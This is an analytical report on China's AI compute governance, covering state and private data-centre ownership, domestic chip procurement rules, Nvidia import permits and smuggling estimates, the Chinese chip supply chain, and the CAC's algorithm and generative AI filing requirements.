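In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a proposal for a more centralised computing network. Unnamed sources said the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, mostly from government bonds and state investment funds. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would operate most of the sites, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. The aim was to connect the scattered sites into one network by 2028.

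Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment in January 2025, when they published guidelines for national data infrastructure. It also called the sum "peanuts", at roughly $60 billion a year when the largest American cloud companies were on course to spend $760 billion in 2026.

Trivium is right about the headline number, but the most important part of Bloomberg's report for oversight was who would operate the data centres, which the old projection does not show. If the carriers ran most of the new sites, the state could allocate the sites' capacity as an owner, without a new law. But the plan was at an early stage, and its total excluded spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg could not establish how the network would work alongside those firms' data centres.

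Officials have since announced a larger sum and given private companies a bigger role. In April the Communist Party leadership made computing one of the "six networks", an investment programme that also covers water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. On 31 July the NDRC said computing would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. Its spokesman said the money would come mainly from enterprises, with "enormous room for private investment", according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

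The NDRC did not divide the 4 trillion between state and private companies. The total may include Bloomberg's 2 trillion, in which case state firms would account for about half, but the two figures may cover different things. The word "enterprises" does not clarify the split, since it also applies to state firms such as China Mobile.

### How much does the state operate?

The Chinese government has not published a breakdown of AI compute by owner. The best available substitute is spending by large companies, and the private ones spend much more than the state-owned ones.

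| Company | Period in 2026 | Spending (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile (state) | First half, computing network | 15.6 |
| Tencent (private) | Second quarter, all capital spending | 52.8 |
| Alibaba (private) | Second quarter, all capital spending | 67.7 |

China Mobile spent about 7.8 billion yuan per quarter. If China Telecom and China Unicom each spent as much, the three carriers together spent about 23 billion, compared with 120 billion for Tencent and Alibaba. The carriers would then account for 16% of the five companies' total. Tencent's and Alibaba's figures include some spending on things other than AI, and some of the money may have gone abroad, but the comparison also leaves out ByteDance and every other private buyer.

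It also leaves out local governments' computing centres and the national supercomputers. These probably add less computing power than you would expect from the number of projects. The state spent roughly 24 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) on data centres in 2024, according to procurement records that Reuters reviewed. Tencent's capital spending the following year was 79 billion yuan.

As a rough guess, state bodies operate between a fifth and a third of China's AI compute and private companies operate the rest. The upper end allows for older state-funded centres, which a comparison of current spending would miss. A published count by owner could easily change this estimate.

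The state's share may soon rise. On 6 November 2026 China Mobile said it would invest more than 100 billion yuan in computing in 2027 and double its AI capacity in each of the next two years. If the other two carriers did the same while Alibaba and Tencent kept spending at their mid-2026 rate, the three carriers would account for 38% of the five companies' spending. This estimate is generous to the carriers, because Tencent's spending had nearly tripled in a year and Alibaba's had grown by 75%.

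The carriers that operate data centres may not decide what those centres compute. They rent out capacity, so a private developer may be training a model on state-owned chips under an ordinary commercial contract.

### Spare capacity and frontier training

The network is best suited to spare capacity. A half-empty centre in Gansu gains from joining because it can sell computing time that would otherwise go unused. A company training a leading model would lose time and money by letting others in, because its chips are already busy and arranged for one large job. Tencent's president told investors that the company had wanted to buy more chips in 2025 but could not get them.

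The network is least likely to reach the compute that matters most for safety. Better scheduling software would not change this by itself, partly because private owners have no duty to accept jobs from the network. In a war or other emergency, Beijing could take over a private cluster without using the network, because China's 2010 defence mobilisation law allows the state to requisition civilian resources.

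The state could direct frontier training more easily if it owned the machines. In July 2026 Sugon completed a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips in Zhengzhou and connected it to the national supercomputing network. China Mobile is also planning several very large clusters. With a few sites like these, officials could give a favoured developer enough compute to train a leading model, and could set conditions on its use, without scheduling work across different owners' machines.

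Such conditions would matter most to developers that have no large clusters of their own. A start-up that rented all its training capacity from China Mobile could lose it if the carrier ended the contract, while Alibaba could keep training in its own data centres. So for now, the state can offer compute to companies it wants to help much more easily than it can withhold compute from the companies that already have the most.

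## Can Beijing decide which chips are installed?

Beijing has more control over which chips go into a data centre than over what those chips compute. Since 2025, officials have pushed buyers towards Chinese chips through procurement law, lists of approved products, import permits and unpublished instructions. These measures have the most force at sites built with public money. The largest private companies still order American chips in huge numbers, though Beijing has limited their access to the more powerful ones.

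### Published rules

The Government Procurement Law, in force since 2003, requires government bodies and public institutions to buy domestic goods unless they are unavailable in China on reasonable terms. A university, for example, can seek to buy foreign AI chips under this exception by arguing that no Chinese chip runs its software. The law does not cover purchases by companies, even state-owned ones such as China Mobile.

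Lists of approved products apply more widely. On 26 May 2026 two state evaluation centres, one for information security and one for secrecy, certified nine Chinese AI chips as "secure and reliable" for three years. *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (Li Na, 2026) lists two chips from Huawei, two from Alibaba and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads. By late September the centres had added Huawei's Ascend 950 and a chip from Kunlunxin, a unit of Baidu, bringing the total to eleven.

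Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* describes the list as a de facto catalogue for government agencies, central state-owned enterprises and other buyers covered by Xinchuang, the campaign to replace Western technology in sensitive Chinese systems. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* more cautiously calls it a reference standard. Chipmakers choose whether to submit their products, so a chip's absence does not necessarily mean it failed. Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chipmakers, was absent in May even though Beijing had put it on a separate Xinchuang list in December 2025.

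The evaluators mainly assess dependence on foreigners. The highest of their three levels requires the key stages of design and production to take place in China, according to the technology site IT168 (2026). They also examine intellectual property, continuity of supply, disclosure of known risks and maintenance. A chip that meets all these criteria could still be used to train a dangerous model.

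Beijing also reviews the security of foreign products, and a negative finding can close much of the market. In 2023 it banned the American memory maker Micron from critical infrastructure, and by 2025 Micron had decided to leave China's server chip market. Nvidia faced a review of its processors in 2025. During the review, officials urged AI companies to buy Chinese chips, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

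### The guidance of November 2025

The government has never published its strictest known rule. Reuters' *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) cites two unnamed sources who said that new data centre projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The order covered Nvidia's H20, H200 and B200, of which Washington then allowed only the H20 to be sold in China.

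The sources could not say whether the order applied nationwide or only in some provinces, and they did not identify the agency behind it. Reuters did not know how many projects the order affected, but reported that most Chinese data centres had received some state funding for construction. If officials applied "any state funds" literally, the rule would cover far more than government-owned sites.

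The 30% cut-off probably made the order easier to enforce. Builders usually install chips near the end of a project, so most sites below the cut-off would have had to cancel chip orders rather than remove installed chips. The harder cases were the nearly finished sites, over which officials kept discretion.

### Shares of 50% and 80%

The ban followed a looser quota. In August 2025 Beijing began requiring data centres to buy at least half their chips from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. The article does not cite an official text or explain how officials would measure the share.

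The Chinese share of a data centre can be much higher when measured by number of chips than by computing speed. Suppose a centre has 1,000 Nvidia H100s, each counted as 1,000 × 10^12 operations per second, and 1,000 of the Huawei cards in Xiamen's manual, each rated at 280 × 10^12. Half its chips are Chinese, but they provide only 22% of its computing speed (280 ÷ 1,280). With four Huawei cards for every H100, 80% of the chips would be Chinese, but the H100s would still provide 47% of the speed.

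The draft 2 trillion yuan plan of June 2026 sets a minimum domestic share of 80% for what Bloomberg called "technology such as AI chips". But the earlier guidance should already require the plan's data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, because the plan relies mainly on state money. The 80% may also cover memory and networking equipment, or the planners may have expected exemptions because Chinese chipmakers could not supply enough.

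### Cheaper electricity

Local governments have offered incentives too. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Centres using Nvidia chips did not qualify. Technology companies had complained about the cost of running Chinese chips, which needed roughly 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output.

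At half price, a site using 1.3 to 1.5 times as much electricity as an equivalent Nvidia site would pay 65–75% as much for it. If electricity makes up about 5% of total costs, as the ChinaTalk estimate suggests, the saving is less than 2% of the total. The discount offsets the Chinese chips' higher electricity use but is unlikely to persuade a company that prefers Nvidia's software. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the provinces still offer the discounts.

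### Import permits for private companies

Beijing has more control over private companies when they import chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the government told technology companies in August 2025 to stop using the H20. After Washington approved sales of the H200, Chinese officials rationed it. In July 2026 they reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference.

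Two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, said that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile would add roughly 600 EFLOPS, equal to 23% of China's official AI capacity in September. If the figure is right, Beijing was giving up a lot of compute to protect its chipmakers.

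The estimate of 600,000 stockpiled chips may be too high. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reported that a Chinese university agreed in October to pay 437,350 yuan, or about $65,000, for each of two H200s. Even if that price included a large dealer markup, most of the stockpile must have come from other sales, unless it is much smaller than the sources said.

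### Do buyers comply?

The clearest sign of compliance is a halted data centre project in a northwestern province. A private company had received state money for the site and planned to fill it with Nvidia chips, but one of Reuters' sources said the guidance had stopped the project before construction began. This shows that officials can stop a private project over its choice of chips, at least when public money is involved.

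Public records suggest such cases are far from universal. Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company filings and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan designed around restricted Nvidia chips. AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that the projects included ventures backed by local governments, universities and regional computing centres. Some were already operating. But the 23 billion yuan includes buildings, power systems and planned spending, and some projects may predate the guidance or have qualified for an exemption. It is unclear whether the thousands of Nvidia chips planned for one site in Gansu ever arrived.

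Small purchases can be hard to spot. In June 2026 the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, a state institution under American sanctions, bought a batch of Nvidia graphics cards and desktop AI computers for 148,500 yuan. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found the sale on the government's procurement website. The notice listed the brand as Yixin, the Chinese supplier's brand, so an official searching for "Nvidia" might have missed it. The purchase was for workstations, so the data centre guidance may not have covered it.

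Nvidia's market share has fallen. Kok and colleagues cite a figure of 55% for 2025, and the research firm IDC puts Nvidia's share of shipments at 34% for the first half of 2026, though the two estimates may use different methods. American export controls also reduced Nvidia's sales, so Chinese rules were not the only cause of the decline.

Private companies have kept buying the Nvidia chips they can get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards in 2026, worth over $35 billion at list price. The cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with American rules, but the order is very large, given that buyers in China took about 4 million AI chips of all kinds in 2025. DeepSeek tried training on Huawei hardware after officials urged it to, then went back to Nvidia.

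Smuggling further weakens Beijing's control. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that smuggled chips supply 22% of Chinese AI companies' compute and chips rented abroad another 24%. If all the smuggled chips are in China, they account for 29% of these companies' compute there (22 ÷ 76). The think tank put total compute at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s by the end of 2026, so the smuggled chips would equal about a million H100s, at least five times the number of H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve. Either customs officers cannot find these chips or their superiors have decided to let them through.

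| Rule | Whom it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government Procurement Law | Government bodies and public institutions | In force, with exceptions |
| "Secure and reliable" list | In practice, government agencies and central state firms | Eleven AI chips certified; the first nine certificates expire in May 2029 |
| 50% domestic share | Data centres; exact scope unclear | Stricter guidance has overtaken it at state-funded sites |
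| Ban on foreign AI chips | New data centres with any state money | Unpublished; enforcement looks uneven |
| 80% domestic share | Sites in the planned national build-out | A draft in June 2026; adoption unconfirmed |
| Electricity discounts | Large data centres in some western provinces | Reported in 2025; current status unclear |
| H200 import permits | Companies buying the chip | Small quantities approved; Nvidia has stopped shipping |

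### Could the same tools carry safety conditions?

All these rules concern whose chips a company buys. Under the 2025 guidance, a state-funded site with 100,000 Ascend chips complies regardless of what it trains, while a state-funded site with eight Nvidia chips does not. No rule in the table limits training compute or requires a developer to report a training run.

Safety rules would still require some of the same administrative work. To enforce the ban on foreign chips, officials must know which sites are under construction, how far along they are and which chips they contain. The March 2025 census, about seven months before the guidance, included questions about planned sites and domestic chip shares. Officials could use the same inventory to find large clusters, but they would also need to know what people were running on them.

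Beijing could most easily impose conditions through state funding. A ministry could require any site that takes public money to keep logs of large training jobs and report those above a compute threshold. Since most data centres have received some state funding, this could cover much of the country. It would miss developers that could afford to refuse the money, which are likely to include the companies with the largest private clusters.

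Beijing could add a technical requirement to its approved list. For example, evaluators could reserve their higher levels for chips with the tamper-resistant meters that Ansari describes, and existing products would have to meet the new standard when their certificates expired. But the meters may take until about 2030 to develop. Private companies can also buy chips that are not on the list, and Alibaba designs its own.

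Officials have experience stopping projects before construction, both through energy reviews and, in the northwestern case, because of the chips the project planned to use. To require approval for large clusters, they would also need a size threshold, which the chip rules lack, and technical staff who could judge whether a proposed cluster was dangerous. That is much harder than judging whether its chips are Chinese.

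Import permits give Beijing its most direct leverage over the big private developers, and it has already tied them to a specific use by approving H200s for training. It could ask developers to report on that training in return. But companies don't need import permits for chips made in China, so Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency is weakening one of its strongest forms of leverage over them. To keep comparable leverage, it would have to control who receives the Chinese chips.

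## Who controls the supply of Chinese AI chips?

Only a few companies handle a Chinese AI chip before it reaches a data centre. SMIC, which manufactures processors, and CXMT, which makes memory, control the scarcest steps, and state bodies hold large stakes in both. Beijing could use that position to count new chips, decide who gets them and set conditions on their design. Its only reported intervention so far has been to help Huawei. Chinese-made chips provided only about a third of the compute available to Chinese companies in early 2026.

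### From design to data centre

Most Chinese AI chip companies own no factories. Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, Moore Threads and MetaX design chips and pay a foundry to make them, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). The foundry prints circuits onto silicon wafers, each of which yields many small pieces called dies. An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and memory fast enough to supply them with data. The best memory for this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. A packaging company then mounts the logic and memory together and connects them.

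Huawei designs Ascend chips, builds them into servers and sells complete systems, doing more of this work itself than its rivals do. One system links 384 chips across 16 racks, and another, planned for late 2026, will link 8,192, according to the research group Epoch AI.

| Stage | Main companies | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei | Private; employees hold the shares through a union |
| Design | Cambricon, Hygon, T-Head, Kunlunxin | Cambricon and Hygon are listed and have roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences; T-Head belongs to Alibaba and Kunlunxin to Baidu |
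| Logic dies | SMIC | Listed; state bodies are the largest shareholders |
| Memory | CXMT, XMC | State funds and local governments are major investors |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Listed; a central state conglomerate controls JCET |
| Servers | Huawei, Sugon, Inspur | Sugon and Inspur are listed, with state-linked main shareholders |

The state has the most control over the middle of this chain, where factories cost the most. CSIS puts government support for chip self-sufficiency at more than $100 billion. The Hoover Institution's *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (2023) names SMIC and another foundry group, Hua Hong, among the main beneficiaries of earlier state support. It also finds that only Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, had achieved a commercial breakthrough.

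American rules are pushing Chinese designers towards SMIC, because designers that lose access to foreign factories have to queue for Chinese ones. TSMC in Taiwan made many of the logic dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025. Huawei ordered them through another company, Sophgo, to get around the controls. The American rule of November 2026, which also covers overseas rentals, gives foreign foundries and packagers fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Biren now has its chips made and packaged in China.

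### How many chips does China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the compute Nvidia will produce in 2026, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. The Institute for Progress (IFP) had forecast that all Chinese chipmakers together would produce 1–4% as much compute as American companies in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026.

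Huawei accounts for about 78% of the Chinese-made compute counted in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. If it kept that share in 2026, Chinese designers would together produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The total could be higher if smaller designers are growing faster than Huawei. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Cambricon was expected to dominate the domestic market alongside Huawei.

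Epoch built its 2026 estimate by working out how much memory Huawei could get.

| Ascend model | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect, but Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will need Chinese HBM, more smuggling or more chips that can use slower memory.

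The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. Huawei's recent behaviour also suggests a shortage. In early December it asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026).

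Manufacturing capacity is scarce too. Export controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines, so its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called manufacturing capacity a more immediate constraint than design ability. An analyst told Kok and colleagues in November that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

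Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* describes plans by SMIC, Hua Hong and several Huawei-linked chipmakers to build more factories. But extra logic dies are of limited use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch projects that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, little more than in 2026. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it would produce 12–18 million in 2030.

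### The case for a control point

If a few Chinese factories make nearly all the chips, Chinese officials can oversee compute at those factories and no longer have to rely on data centres to declare what they own.

Factory and sales records could provide a much better register. SMIC knows how many wafers it made for each designer, packagers know how many working chips they assembled, and designers know who bought them. Officials could compare these records with the card numbers that computing centres in Xiamen already have to report, and look for any chip that left the factory but never appeared in a data centre. The number of large sales would be manageable. If Huawei put every Ascend 950 it made in 2026 into a system of 8,192 chips, it would sell only about 130 systems.

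While chips are scarce, officials could also decide who gets them. Huawei's output for 2026 would fill fewer than nine clusters of the size covered by the American order of 2023, so whoever allocates those chips has a large say in which developers can build a frontier cluster from new Chinese hardware. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would be especially vulnerable because, as Kok and colleagues report, they would have to rent capacity from their rivals. This power would weaken if Chinese output grew as much as in Epoch's optimistic scenario.

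Beijing could also require monitoring features in the chips. It would have to negotiate with perhaps a dozen designers, and a rule for Huawei alone would cover most of the compute they produce. Software that logs large training jobs could be ready sooner than tamper-resistant meters. But Huawei has released many parts of its Ascend software as open source, which would make it easier for a skilled customer to remove the logging. New hardware features would also not cover the 1.25 million Ascend chips that, by ChinaTalk's count, are already in China.

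### Did officials ration SMIC's output?

The best evidence that Beijing can direct chip production is a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025. Its unnamed sources said that officials had begun to intervene and were trying to give Huawei priority. This could mean anything from a formal quota to informal requests, and Beijing has not published an order. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) summarises the report more strongly, as saying that the authorities were rationing SMIC's output and steering it to Huawei.

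Later events are consistent with the report but don't prove it. Huawei's output nearly doubled in 2026, as it might if officials had given the company priority. But Huawei also switched to smaller dies that are less likely to contain a defect, so it should get more usable silicon from each wafer. It would probably be one of SMIC's most important customers even without government help. And Liang and Li's 15 chipmakers were still competing for capacity in July 2026, so officials had apparently not dictated who would get it.

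The report is probably right that officials intervened. SMIC's largest shareholders are state bodies, the shortage is real, and Beijing has treated Huawei as a national champion for years. It is much less certain that officials have a regular procedure for dividing SMIC's output, or that they could apply one to 15 designers with competing claims.

Huawei still chooses which customers can train models on the chips made from the wafers it is given, and no comparable report shows officials telling it which developers should receive Ascends. Officials have come closer to this with foreign chips. They set limits on H200 purchases for named companies, and in September 2026 they signalled that some companies could buy a new Nvidia workstation chip, according to Liu in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*. Officials could allocate Ascends in the same way, but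 so far they seem to have wanted Huawei to sell as many as it can make.

### Huawei's own power

The large number of Chinese chip designers is a fairly weak objection to the control-point argument. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reported in the state-run Global Times that more than ten had adapted their chips to a new model from the AI company SenseTime by the day of its release. But most designers are small, and they need the same scarce manufacturing capacity, so officials who could see the order books of SMIC and the main memory makers would not need to visit every designer.

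Huawei is a bigger problem because it is trying to bring its whole supply chain in-house. The research firm SemiAnalysis says Huawei wants to control the manufacture of its logic dies, memory and packaging. Huawei has spent more than $9 billion on tools, both to equip factories and to copy the tools, and it created a toolmaker, SiCarrier, that raised $2.8 billion. In 2025, SemiAnalysis thought that factories it believes Huawei owns could together overtake SMIC within about a year. SMIC's order book was full in November 2026, which suggests that these factories have not yet relieved the shortage.

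Officials can currently check Huawei's sales figures against SMIC's wafer records. They would lose that independent check if Huawei succeeded in making its own dies and memory, packaging them and selling the finished systems, because nearly every record would then come from Huawei. Beijing could still order the company to hand over its records, and few Chinese executives would refuse. But officials would depend on Huawei's engineers to interpret those records, and they would be reluctant to punish a company that the country's chip strategy relies on.

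Huawei already learns a lot about its customers. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but even with their help DeepSeek could not complete the run. A supplier that provides such support can find out who is attempting a large training run well before a regulator does. Beijing could require suppliers to pass that information on. Customers would object because Huawei also trains its own models and rents out computing power, so the requirement would give a competitor a formal role in monitoring them.

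Officials also have reason to avoid strict rules because they want to sell more Chinese chips. Many developers still prefer Nvidia, and compulsory monitoring would give them another reason to avoid Ascend chips. MIIT would have conflicting goals, because it both promotes the chip industry and runs the compute register. This conflict should ease as Nvidia's chips become harder to get, since buyers without an alternative have to accept the conditions attached to Chinese ones. A rule that also covered foreign chips would remove the disadvantage, at least for companies that declared their foreign chips.

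No published Chinese rule requires anyone to track a domestic AI chip after its sale. Data centres large enough for MIIT's register must report their equipment, but sellers do not have to tell the government where each chip went, and buyers can resell chips without notifying anyone. SMIC, Huawei and the chip packagers almost certainly have the records needed for a good register, but the government has not said that it collects them.

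### The compute that this would miss

Controls on Chinese factories do not apply to chips made elsewhere. ChinaTalk made two estimates of the total compute available to Chinese companies in early 2026, one by adding up every source of supply and the other from what Chinese models need for training and use. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
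|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| All sources | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Chinese-made chips were 32% of the total and half of the compute inside China. The three sources inside China add up to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, close enough to the official figure of about 1.6 million for the end of 2025 to make both more believable. However, ChinaTalk's ranges are too wide to show whether the official figure includes smuggled chips.

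#### Foreign chips bought legally

ChinaTalk is most confident about this estimate because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. Nearly half the compute comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, so it runs models much better than you would expect from its H100-equivalent figure.

This group could grow quickly. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered 3 million workstation cards. If each card is a quarter as fast as an H100, which is only a guess, the order equals 750,000 H100-equivalents, not far short of Huawei's output for 2026. Beijing can limit such purchases at the border, but it cannot expect Washington to approve Nvidia chips with added Chinese monitoring features.

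#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate than ChinaTalk: 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on the way to legitimate customers, then allowed for undiscovered cases. It also estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their deals. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch puts at 10% to 80%.

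Smuggling had probably grown further by late 2026, when IFP's figures implied about a million H100-equivalents. Chinese officials may know about some of these chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap of about $3 billion would be enough to buy roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the largest American smuggling case. If those servers contained restricted chips, Chinese customs had a record of their arrival. Selling such chips inside China is not illegal, so dealers and their customers have less reason to hide from the Chinese government than from the American one.

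#### Chips rented abroad

This is the largest source in ChinaTalk's count and the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk started with known clusters, especially one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and then added an allowance for undiscovered ones. IFP also estimated about 1 million H100-equivalents, but for the end of 2026. Before Washington's new rule, IFP expected the total to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

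Chinese companies seem able to use these rented chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a training run does not need a fast connection to the people who ordered it. Many of the rented chips are also newer and faster than anything for sale in China, so some of the most capable Chinese models could be trained in data centres that use no Chinese-made chips.

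The new American rule may shrink this source. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, Kok and colleagues report. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American-owned customers. As long as Chinese companies can rent chips there, Beijing can tell them what they may train, but to check that they comply it would have to rely on what the companies report or get records from a foreign data centre operator.

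## Do algorithm and model filings reach training?

Officials cannot learn from a register of chips what a model trained on them can do. CAC, the internet regulator, learns more about this through two filing systems, one for algorithms and one for generative AI services. Both apply only once a company offers a product or service to the public in China, so a developer can train a model, use it in-house and probably publish its weights without filing anything.

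### Algorithm filing

The older system dates from March 2022 and was aimed at news feeds, video apps and online shops. It covers algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter search results or make scheduling decisions. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's guide to China's AI rules, explains that companies must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices.

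Companies have to file an algorithm only if their service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", the official term for being able to spread views or bring people together for a cause. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" extended the duty to services that produce artificial text, voices and images, and to the companies that supply their technology.

To file an algorithm, a company submits a letter of commitment, a statement of how it manages algorithm security, a self-assessment and a summary for publication, according to the Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The company has ten working days after launching the service to file, so the algorithm is already in use when officials see the filing. They then have 30 working days to respond.

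### A generative AI filing, step by step

The generative AI measures took effect in August 2023. An earlier draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before opening to the public, but the final text requires this only for services with public opinion attributes or mobilisation capabilities (Library of Congress, 2023). The measures do not define those terms. A general chatbot clearly qualifies, but a tool that only designs machine parts might not.

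Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a consultancy's guide, directs companies that developed or significantly modified the underlying model to complete a full filing. A company that only calls a model someone else has filed can complete a simpler registration with its local CAC office.

For a full filing, the company tests its own model. The tests come from a national standard in force since November 2025, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates into English. The standard is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction, it supports the filing process.

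| Part of the assessment | Minimum in the standard |
|---|---|
| List of blocked keywords | 10,000, updated weekly |
| Questions to test the model's output | 2,000, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 |
| Share of sampled output free of listed risks | 90% |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data, 96% of them acceptable |

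The test questions must cover 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which range from inciting subversion to spreading pornography or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and twelve are commercial wrongs or violations of people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance. The questions a model should not refuse cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

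Developers also have to sample each source of training data before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". They have to sample the data again after collection.

The company sends its results to the provincial CAC office, which forwards them to the national office. The filing normally includes a safety self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling data, the keyword list and the test questions. Once CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's filing number, and the company must display that number and the model's name in its product.

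The measures set no deadline for a decision, and CAC's notices do not give processing times, but they do show a growing caseload. CAC completed 446 filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, with another 955 applications registered locally, according to CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Beijing companies accounted for 325 of the filings, or about a quarter, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

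CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, about three per working day. Provincial offices do some of the work first, but at that pace national reviewers are unlikely to study each model in depth. The totals also count services rather than models, so they do not measure how many Chinese developers are training their own large models.

### Where the duty begins

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the translation published by AGORA, covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public.

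| What the developer does | Must it file? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model and keeps it private | No |
| Uses the model inside the company | No |
| Publishes the weights for download | Probably not; the measures do not mention weights |
| Offers the model only to users abroad | No, though export rules may apply |
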